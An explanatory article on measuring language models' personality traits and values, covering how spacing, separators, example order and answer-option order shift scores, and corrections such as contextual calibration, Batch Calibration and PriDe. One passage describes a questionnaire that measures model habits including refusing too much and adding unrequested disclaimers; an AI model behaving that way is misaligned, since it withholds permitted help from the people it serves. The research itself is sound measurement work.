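# How prompt format and answer order affect measurements of language models' traits and values

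## What does it mean to measure a trait or a value in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of writing to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models personality questionnaires, value surveys and opinion polls written for people, and reported the results as the models' traits, values or opinions. This practice is called LLM psychometrics (an LLM is a large language model, and psychometrics is the science of building and checking psychological tests). There is now enough research to fill reviews such as *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) alone draws on 50 models and 45 human questionnaires.

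Measurements of a model's traits and values depend partly on prompt format, which is the layout of the text the model receives, as distinct from its content. Format includes spacing, separators, capitalization, option labels and order. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) collects several effects of format. For example, the same model can show a different personality profile when the answer options are labeled with numbers instead of letters.

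### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To write a passage, the program running the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

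Researchers turn this into a test by writing a prompt, the input text, whose natural continuation is an answer. A personality item might look like this:

> Here is a statement about you: "I am the life of the party ..."

The statement comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of more than 3,000 items. It is part of a scale that measures extraversion, one of the "Big Five" traits used in most personality research. The other four are openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

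Many studies add further text to the prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) placed a short biography before each item and asked the model to respond as that person. One biography describes an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the scale, which gives 1,250 versions of every item.

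After "Answer:", the model produces a probability distribution over the next token, and researchers commonly get an answer from it in one of three ways. The most direct is to look at the probabilities of the option labels. If the model gives A 0.05, B 0.10, C 0.20, D 0.45 and E 0.20, a researcher can take the most likely label, D, which counts as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, or the probability-weighted mean, 3.65. Some probability usually goes to tokens that are not options. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found that most of their 13 small models put 10 to 15 percent there, and they rescaled the rest to add up to one. Researchers began using this method with models that followed instructions badly, because the models' written continuations were hard to interpret (*Look at the Text*, 2024).

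A second way is to let the model write its answer and record the letter or number. Researchers can also restrict the vocabulary so that the model can only produce a valid option. Because the program draws tokens at random, the answer may vary between attempts, so careful researchers repeat the question. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each item 30 times and averaged the answers. For the seven models that also exposed their probabilities, these averages agreed almost perfectly with the readings from the probabilities (mean correlation .999), as one would expect if the repeated answers are draws from the same distribution.

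The third way is to let the model answer in its own words and then classify the text. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, used the same model to write an opinion and then match it to one of the survey's options. Free text is closer to how people use chatbots, but the classifier can make mistakes. The methods also don't always agree. *My Answer is C* (2024) documents that the first-token probabilities can favour one option while the written answer gives another.

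### From answers to a trait score

A questionnaire measures each trait with several statements, and on a typical scale about half of them are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score. For extraversion, "Am the life of the party" is positively keyed and "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed. Under IPIP's rule, answers to a positively keyed item score from 1 point for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate". A reverse-keyed item flips the points, so a raw answer of *v* scores 6 − *v*. A model with raw answers of 3.65 on the party item and 2.30 on the talking item therefore scores 3.65 and 3.70, an average of about 3.68. IPIP adds up the points, while Serapio-García and colleagues average them, so that each trait score runs from 1.00 to 5.00.

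Reverse-keyed items are meant to keep respondents attentive, and they offer some, though uneven, protection against people who agree with everything. The table applies the scoring rule to IPIP's 50-item questionnaire for two imaginary respondents who each tick the same box for every item without reading any of them. IPIP scores emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, and calls its fifth scale intellect or imagination.

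| Scale | Positive / reverse-keyed items | Always "very accurate" | Always "very inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 / 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 6 / 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 / 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Emotional stability | 2 / 8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Intellect or imagination | 7 / 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The first respondent comes out as anxious and imaginative, the second as calm and rather dull, and neither profile looks absurd. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) warn that a model can likewise pick one option blindly and still receive a plausible mean and standard deviation. If a model always produces the letter A, whatever text it labels, a behaviour called position-lock, then reversing the options would move the model from one column of the table to the other.

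The five answer options in these examples form a Likert scale, a graded set of responses that often runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Value questionnaires often use graded responses too. One used by Serapio-García and colleagues describes a person and asks respondents to rate how much they resemble that person on a six-point scale.

Other studies use a forced choice, where the respondent must pick one of the listed options and cannot abstain. The options may be "agree" and "disagree", or they may be statements about different traits, such as "I start conversations" (extraversion) and "I pay attention to details" (conscientiousness). If a test has ten such pairs and the researcher counts the choices, the two trait scores always add up to ten, so a respondent low on both traits can get the same scores as one high on both. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding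 in LLMs* (2026) therefore rejects simple counting for comparisons between language models and fits a statistical model that estimates each trait from the choices.

A few-shot prompt adds worked examples before the question. Jurafsky and Martin give one with two solved computer science problems followed by an unsolved third. The examples seem to help mainly by demonstrating the task and the answer format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Personality items have no right answer, so the researcher has to choose which letter to give as the answer in each example.

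### Invariance

A meaning-preserving change alters a prompt in a way that should not affect a respondent who reads the content. Invariance means that the score stays the same under such changes. Parallel-forms reliability is an older, closely related idea from psychology that two versions of a test with equivalent content should give the same result.

The definition needs one precaution, which is to compare contents and not letters. Write *p*(ℓ | *x*) for the probability of label ℓ after prompt *x*, and *v*ₓ(ℓ) for the points that belong to the text standing behind that label in *x*. The score is then

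*S*(*x*) = Σ *p*(ℓ | *x*) · *v*ₓ(ℓ), summed over the labels,

and a model is invariant under a meaning-preserving change *g* if *S*(*g*(*x*)) = *S*(*x*). When *g* is a reordering of the options, Song and colleagues call this option-order symmetry.

A test item might pair the statement "I start conversations" with two options, A for "agree" (1 point) and B for "disagree" (0 points). If a model puts a probability of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, its score is 0.8. Suppose the options are then swapped, so that A means "disagree" and B means "agree". A model that follows the content now puts 0.8 on B and still scores 0.8. A position-locked model keeps 0.8 on A whatever A means, so its score drops to 0.2 and it appears reserved instead of sociable. Many cases fall in between. If the model put 0.5 on each letter after the swap, it would score 0.5, which suggests that both content and position affected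 its answers.

Models with the same average score can still answer differently. A model that always answers 3 and a model that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half both average 3. Schwager and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the distance is two steps.

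Researchers have tried many kinds of change, and most fall under one of these headings:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and separators | (A). Very accurate | A = Very accurate |
| Option labels | A to E | I to V |
| Option order | "Very accurate" first | "Very inaccurate" first |
| Question order | Party item, then worry item | Worry item, then party item |
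| Order of worked examples | Example 1, then example 2 | Example 2, then example 1 |
| Paraphrase | "Is talkative" | "Has a lot to say" |

Question order matters only if the model can see its earlier questions or answers. Contreras opened a fresh conversation for every item, and Serapio-García and colleagues scored each item separately, so question order could not have affected the results of either study. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave every model the items in the same fixed order. All the models were therefore tested under the same order, but we can't tell from one order whether another would have changed the scores.

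Some changes in the table are more certain to preserve meaning than others. Using Roman numerals as labels clearly doesn't change what an answer means. A paraphrase might, since someone could honestly feel that they have a lot to say without being talkative. Schwager and colleagues concede they cannot verify that all their variants are equivalent. A change in a model's answers is therefore harder to explain away when only the labels differ than when the wording does.

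Human respondents provide a useful but imperfect standard. IPIP tells its users that they may choose almost any presentation, because format has little effect on the reliability and validity of the measurement. But survey researchers have known since at least the 1980s that the order of response options can influence people's answers. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a model's results to be identical across formats and answer orders, but the shifts should be small relative to the differences the test is supposed to detect.

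*Position* (2025) uses the psychologists' term "measurement invariance" to mean that a test measures the same thing in different groups, such as humans and language models. A model's answers could stay the same under every change in the table even if the test doesn't measure the same thing in the model as in humans.

### No answer key

Format also affects factual tests, but the problem is easier to handle there because the questions have correct answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 programming questions correctly when the options are lettered and 62 when they are numbered. A researcher can adopt the letters and conclude that the numbered format understated what the model could do. If the same model scores 4.1 for extraversion with letters and 2.9 with numbers, the researcher can't choose between the formats this way, because an item like "I am the life of the party" has no correct answer.

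Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) built their study on this point in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*. They compared prompts used by three other research groups. One had lettered options, one had numbered options, and one asked for a rating from 1 to 5. All three were sensible ways to give the test, and there is no answer key to show which is most accurate. If they yield different personalities, the researcher therefore has no grounds for keeping the preferred result and dismissing the rest as noise. This is true even though the comparison cannot isolate which detail is responsible for any difference, since the prompts also vary in wording and in whether the statement comes before or after the options.

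Without an answer key, evidence has to come from elsewhere. Invariance is one source, and agreement between the items of a scale is another, though weaker than it seems. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and obtained five scales with high internal consistency (at least .93 on a measure whose maximum is 1). Contreras then had 151 people rate what the models wrote in response to ordinary requests. The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched those ratings, with an average correlation of .09. The human ratings were noisy, but they agreed much better with the ratings of a panel of AI judges (.51), so the models' responses did differ in ways the questionnaire could have detected.

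It can also be unclear whose trait a score describes. Schwager and colleagues point out that the text that poses the question may also define the persona who answers it. Serapio-García and colleagues relied on this when they used their biographies to vary the answers, and they found the resulting scores reliable and valid for some models under some prompts. Gupta and colleagues replied that this is like having one person impersonate many people and then treating the results as a population. The objection seems right if the claim is about a character that the model has by default, but it has less force if the claim is only that the model can play a described person consistently.

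A statement such as "this model is agreeable" or "this model leans left" is a persona-level attribution, meaning that it describes the model as a character with traits, opinions or values. Readers will expect the trait to persist over time, in differently worded questions and in conversations that contain no questionnaire. But the score used to support the statement is an average of token probabilities, or of answers sampled from them, under one particular arrangement of the prompt text. When does such a score justify a claim about character?

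## How far can spacing, separators and the order of examples change an answer?

Researchers first measured format effects as changes in accuracy on tasks with right answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and the changes they found were very large. Later studies found smaller effects in stronger models and traced part of the variation to how researchers score answers.

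### The order of worked examples

In 2021, people usually got GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model, to do a task by giving it a few-shot prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give this one:

> Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
> Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
> Input: Amazing. Sentiment:

The model's answer is whichever word it gives the higher probability, "Positive" or "Negative". Zhao and colleagues tested sets of four examples like these in every order on a small version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3 percent, close to guessing, to 93.4 percent, close to the best systems of the time.

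Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85 percent accuracy on film reviews and others about 50 percent. They found no order that was good in general. One order gave 88.7 percent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6 percent with the next size down, and the orders' scores on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 correlated at only 0.05 with their scores on the 175-billion-parameter version. The largest model's accuracy varied much less on film reviews, but it still varied on other tasks.

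With most of the bad orders, the model gave one answer far too often. Zhao and colleagues explain this with three biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the answer that appears most often in the examples. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat the answers that appear last, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive examples and one negative one, the small GPT-3 called nearly 90 percent of reviews negative. A model that can see its earlier answers to a questionnaire could be influenced in a similar way. Common-token bias is a tendency to choose words that are frequent in the text the model learned from. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

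The biases mostly push all of a model's probabilities in one direction, so it is possible to correct for them. Contextual calibration, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, measures the push by replacing the review with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". The model should then give both answers 50 percent, but with the two examples above it gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. The method divides each answer's probability by the probability the same answer received for "N/A", and picks the answer *y* with the largest result:

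*p*(*y* | review) / *p*(*y* | "N/A").

Suppose a model gives a new review a probability of 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", so its uncorrected answer is "Positive". Calibration divides these by 0.618 and 0.382, giving 0.97 and 1.05, and the answer becomes "Negative". Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy less dependent on the prompt, although Lu and colleagues still saw large differences between example orders after applying it.

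It isn't obvious how to apply this correction to a personality item. Someone asked how well "N/A" describes them might reasonably choose "neither accurate nor inaccurate". Forcing all five options to be equally likely would treat that choice as a bias.

### FormatSpread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format, keeping the examples and their order fixed. Their program, FormatSpread, starts from a grammar, a set of rules for building formats out of parts. The basic part is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. Another string, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. For tasks with listed options, the grammar also sets the style of the labels (A, 1 or I) and the marks around them.

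Sclar and colleagues count two formats as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. For example, "Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - [text] || ANSWER - [text]". A format with "Extract" in place of "Passage" would not be equivalent, because they ruled out synonyms to be sure that the meaning stayed the same. They also excluded combinations of line breaks and separators that would look unnatural.

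FormatSpread then draws a random sample of equivalent formats. Testing hundreds of formats on every question would take a lot of computation, so it tests one format at a time on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and uses the estimates to choose which format to test next. It uses half of its tests to find the best format and half to find the worst. The output is an interval from the lowest accuracy to the highest, and the spread is the width of that interval.

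Across 53 tasks, samples of 10 formats produced a median spread of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst formats. In the most extreme case, on Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, the spread was 76 points. Searches over 320 formats also found extreme spreads in stronger models. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88.

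The two formats below come from a task in which the model reads a short passage and decides which of four kinds of stereotype it involves. They differ only in whether a colon or a space follows the descriptors.

| Format | Accuracy from option probabilities | Accuracy from the written answer |
|---|---|---|
| passage:[text], new line, answer:[text] | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| passage [text], new line, answer [text] | 82.6% | 33.2% |

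Which of these two formats does better depends on the scoring method. Scored by option probabilities, the format with colons did far worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing. But it did better than the other format when Sclar and colleagues checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer.

A format that works well for one model often works badly for another. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second only 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The choice of format can also change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14 percent probability that the other would lead by at least two points under a different format. Using the same format for every model, as many studies do, therefore does not make the comparison fair.

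Sclar and colleagues also looked for patterns that would predict a format's effect. They made two small changes to a format, one after the other, and checked whether accuracy kept moving in the same direction. It did in about a third of cases, which is what random shuffling would produce.

### Newer models

Formatting still had large effects on models released after 2023. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character between worked examples, testing 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's score varied by 18 points and Gemma 2 9B's by 29. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?". Its average over all the characters was 69.3 percent, so scores as low as the one with "?" must have been unusual.

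The variation is smaller when strong models get more conventional formats. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks, using the same kinds of format change as FormatSpread. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On single tasks, the two stronger models still varied by as much as 8 to 10 points.

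The order of examples also seems to matter less than it did in 2021. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, most of them small, and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points when the examples were reordered, nearly as much as when they were replaced with different ones (2.3 points). For GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, the order mattered slightly more than which examples were used.

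A model's size alone is a poor guide to how much the prompt's format changes its answers, although Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the steadiness of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 to scale. Su and colleagues found Llama 3.1 70B just as sensitive to the separator as the 8B version. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no reliable relation between size and how much accuracy varied across prompts. Accuracy on film reviews varied across four prompts by 8 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and by 50 for Mistral 7B.

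Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, give the steadiest results. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third required a single letter. Across these prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0 percent. Shuffling the options had no meaningful effect either. Scores this close to perfect leave little room for variation, but that can't fully explain the stability, because two small reasoning models that scored around 60 percent also moved by less than 2 points.

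Reasoning may help because a law school question has an answer that models can work out regardless of layout. A personality test item like "I am the life of the party" gives them much less to work out, so the same models may be less consistent on such a test.

*The Format Tax* (2026) reports that asking for structured output made every open model in the study worse at reasoning and writing, while recent closed models showed little or no loss. Most of the loss came from the request in the prompt, and restricting the model to valid outputs added little. Letting the model write freely and then reformatting its answer recovered most of the loss.

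### Methods for reducing format sensitivity

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on eight open models and 52 tasks, with an ordinary few-shot prompt as the baseline. Batch Calibration did best. It resembles contextual calibration but estimates the bias from a batch of real questions. It averages each answer's log-probability over the batch, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. This reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight, with very little extra computation.

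Averaging the probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four models, but one bad format could lower the accuracy of the combined answers. A majority vote over several formats is less vulnerable to this, and it reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Training the open models further on varied formats made them more accurate but reduced the spread on only one of the eight.

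Other training methods have also left most of the problem in place. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on many templates per task and compared ways of arranging the training data. The most reliable was to use a single template in each training batch. When they mixed templates in one batch, the updates from different templates pointed in opposite directions on 57 to 64 percent of the model's parameters. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40 to 57 percent of performance. Their templates differ in wording as well as layout, so some of that gap may come from differences in how clearly the prompts state the task.

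Batch Calibration's main assumption, which voting over formats doesn't need, is that all the answers are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90 percent of the time, Batch Calibration's performance dropped more than that of the other methods. Trait questionnaires can easily break the assumption too. If a model agrees with most statements about kindness because it answers as a kind person would, subtracting its average agreement removes part of the trait from the measurement. The method would be safer on a scale with equal numbers of positive and reverse-keyed items, where a kind respondent agrees with about half of the statements.

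### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. If the correct option is "B. Oxygen" and a model writes "The gas is oxygen", a program that looks for the letter B will mark the answer wrong. When one format elicits letters and another elicits sentences, measured accuracy changes even if the model gives the same answer. Comparing the probabilities of the option labels has a similar weakness, because a model that is about to write a sentence may put little probability on any label.

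Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the style of the labels and the way of requesting an answer. They scored the results with conventional methods and then had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when scored by label probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, the conventional scorer could already recognize equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

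Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, but their scorer read only the first character of the output. Average accuracy was 14.2 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for the other prompts, because the outputs began with words such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same outputs for the final answer raised accuracy to 75.5 percent. Large differences between the other prompts remained, but some of these could also be scoring errors because they still used the first-character scorer for multiple-choice tasks.

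Some evidence favours option probabilities over written answers. Seleznyov and colleagues found written answers less stable than option probabilities on all eight of their open models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. They accepted only exact matches, which could explain why the written answers varied so much. Their prompts also contained two worked examples in the same format as the question. These may have kept the probabilities steady by showing the model that a bare answer should come next.

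The reply by Hua and colleagues is convincing for many tests of ability, but it solves only part of the problem for questionnaires. A judge can recognize that "that describes me fairly well" means "moderately accurate", which removes errors in reading the answer, but questionnaires still have no answer key. If a model writes "very accurate" under one format and "moderately inaccurate" under another, a perfect judge will record both answers correctly and the trait score will still change. The score is calculated from the chosen options, so a tendency to favour one letter or position also affects it directly.

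Hua and colleagues' own data suggest that such changes are common. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 percent of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. With Gemma 2 the share was 14 percent on ARC-Challenge and 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. Its overall accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Changes are much less likely to cancel out on a personality scale with ten items. The figures also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, whereas any change of answer on a personality item can alter the score.

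## Why do models favour a letter or a position in a list of options?

Two biases can change a model's answer when researchers reorder the options. Token bias is a preference for a label, such as the letter A, wherever it appears in the list, and position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as first or last, whatever its label. In an ordinary list A always comes first, so the two look the same. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers and chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance. Its developers could not tell from a single ordering whether the letter or the position was responsible.

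### Symbol binding

To answer with a letter, a model has to choose an option and also connect that option's text to its label. Researchers call this connection symbol binding. Song and colleagues give the example of a question with the options "(A) Pizza, (B) Lollipop, (C) French beans". Suppose the model gives A the highest probability, and still does when the options are reordered to "(A) French beans, (B) Lollipops, (C) Pizza". Its answer has changed from pizza to French beans although the question is the same, and the link between letter and text is weak.

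That test shows that something other than content is at work. A further version, which moves the letters and leaves the foods where they were, can separate token bias from position bias:

| What drives the answer | A. Pizza, B. Lollipop, C. French beans | A. French beans, B. Lollipop, C. Pizza | C. Pizza, B. Lollipop, A. French beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for pizza | A (pizza) | C (pizza) | C (pizza) |
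| Preference for the letter A | A (pizza) | A (French beans) | A (French beans) |
| Preference for first place | A (pizza) | A (French beans) | C (pizza) |

A model can know the answer to a question but lack symbol binding, the separate skill of matching that answer to its letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested this skill with prompts that contain the answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours. All the models could write the word "yellow", but not all could reliably pick its letter. One open model, Olmo 7B, learned to do this quite suddenly, improving from near chance to almost perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

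### Moving the labels and the contents separately

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models for both biases. On 1,000 questions with the right answers spread evenly over four letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. GPT-3.5 favoured C, choosing it 32.3 percent of the time. Moving every right answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1 to 68.2 percent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2 percent.

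Zheng and colleagues then made two changes to the prompts. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Any letter could then appear in any position, so any remaining preference had to be for the letter itself, which is token bias. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the texts, which leaves only position bias. They measured bias by calculating the model's accuracy separately for questions with the right answer at A, at B and so on, and taking the standard deviation of these figures. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the normal prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that token bias is the main cause and that position bias is weaker and less regular.

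The conclusion fits GPT-3.5 better than some of the other models. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B kept a marked bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because the preferences for letters and positions had been partly cancelling each other out. Removing the letters also changes the task, since the model has to write out a whole option or the researchers have to compare the probabilities of whole texts. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that letters can also limit position bias. When models wrote their own multiple-choice questions, removing the letters made them put the right answer first more often.

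### How a transformer picks a letter

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the hidden state of the last token determines the model's answer.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traced how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer. Some attention heads, called content gatherers, carry information from the text of the right answer to the last token. Others, called correct letter heads, use that information to find the matching letter and raise its score.

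Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching to check which layers matter. They gave Olmo 7B the same question twice, with the right answer at A and then at B. While the model processed the first version, they replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the second version. Doing this at layer 24 of 32 switched the answer from A to B, and a single attention head accounted for the effect. A few heads in later layers then raised the chosen letter's probability.

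Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced the usual letters with Q, Z, R and X. Halfway through their layers, Olmo and a small Qwen model gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and they switched to the right symbols only in late layers. This looks like an early form of token bias, a pull towards familiar labels that later layers have to override. Wiegreffe and colleagues also cite a study in which changing a single vector in GPT-2 greatly reduced its preference for A.

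Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that two small models choose an option and attach its letter at different times. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the winning option from the models' hidden states. The probes could already identify the winner just after the last option. To test whether the probes were reading a letter or a position, the researchers reassigned the letters at random and left the texts in the same order. The early probes still found the position of the winning text but no longer its letter, while probes near the end of the prompt found the letter but no longer the position.

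If this account is right, position bias could enter while the model compares the options, and token bias could enter afterwards, when the model turns its choice into a letter. This is a conjecture, because Wong and colleagues did not test for either bias. Their questions also had clear winners, which may not be true of an item like "I am the life of the party".

### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, treats the probability of each label as the product of two terms, one for the label and one for the text behind it:

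*p*(label | question, order) ∝ prior(label) × content(text behind the label).

The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to sum to one. The prior covers token and position bias together, because the letters stay in their usual places while the option texts move. PriDe estimates the prior by presenting a question with its options in several orders, so that each text appears with each label equally often, and averaging the logarithm of each label's probability. The content terms then add the same amount to every label, so any difference between the averages comes from the prior.

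Take the statement "I start conversations" from the first section, for a model that is influenced by both content and position. With "agree" behind A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.20. With "agree" behind B, it gives each letter 0.50. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, which is √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.632 for A and √(0.20 × 0.50) = 0.316 for B. Rescaled, the prior is 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B, so the model favours A by two to one. Now divide it out:

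| | "Agree" behind A | "Agree" behind B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed probability of "agree" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "Agree", divided by its label's prior | 0.80 / 0.667 = 1.20 | 0.50 / 0.333 = 1.50 |
| "Disagree", divided by its label's prior | 0.20 / 0.333 = 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.667 = 0.75 |
| Corrected probability of "agree" | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The two orders now give the same answer, but they always will with one question and two options, so their agreement isn't evidence that the method works. A harder test is whether a prior estimated on some questions fits others. PriDe estimates the prior on about 5 percent of the questions and applies the average to the rest. With four options, this takes only about 15 percent more computation than asking each question once.

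PriDe suits questionnaires better than contextual calibration or Batch Calibration. It moves the answer texts between letters, and a model's real tendency to agree moves with the text, so PriDe does not count that tendency as a preference for a letter.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show what the correction leaves behind. They asked 41 open models every question in a set of rotated orders and recorded two things. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen text changes with the order. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. A question whose answer stays with one text lands once on every letter, so only the flipping questions can make the overall totals uneven. It follows that

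unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew.

Two models can answer A equally often even if the order of the options changes one model's choices twice as often as the other's. For example, one model might pick a different option on 40 of 100 two-option questions when the order is reversed, answering A both times on 30 and B both times on 10. Another might do so on only 20, answering A both times on each. Both models answer A 60 percent of the time, and both have an unevenness of 0.10 (0.4 × 0.25 for the first and 0.2 × 0.5 for the second).

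In the experiments, PriDe reduced the skew by about a third on average, spreading the flipping answers more evenly over the letters, but about as many questions still got different answers in different orders. Another method, which multiplies each text's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, removed about a third of the flips, but some of the newly steady answers were wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, while the share of questions that the model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points.

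Researchers can calculate the flip rate and the skew without knowing the right answers, so both measures would work on a personality test. Ok and colleagues prove that reversing the options cancels a preference only where it differs between mirrored letters, as when a model picks A too often and D too rarely. On a personality test with a five-step scale, the middle option stays at C in both orders, so a model that favours the letter C would look the same as one that rates the statement neither accurate nor inaccurate.

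### Why weak evidence gives the bias more room

The same formula predicts when reordering will change an answer. Suppose a model favours A by two to one, as in the worked example, and vary how strongly the content favours "agree":

| "Agree" on content alone | "Agree" when it stands behind A | "Agree" when it stands behind B | Does the likeliest answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Yes |
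| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | No |

The answer changes whenever the odds from the label exceed those from the content. The same two-to-one label preference shifts the probability by 33 percentage points when the content is neutral and by 7 when it is nearly decisive.

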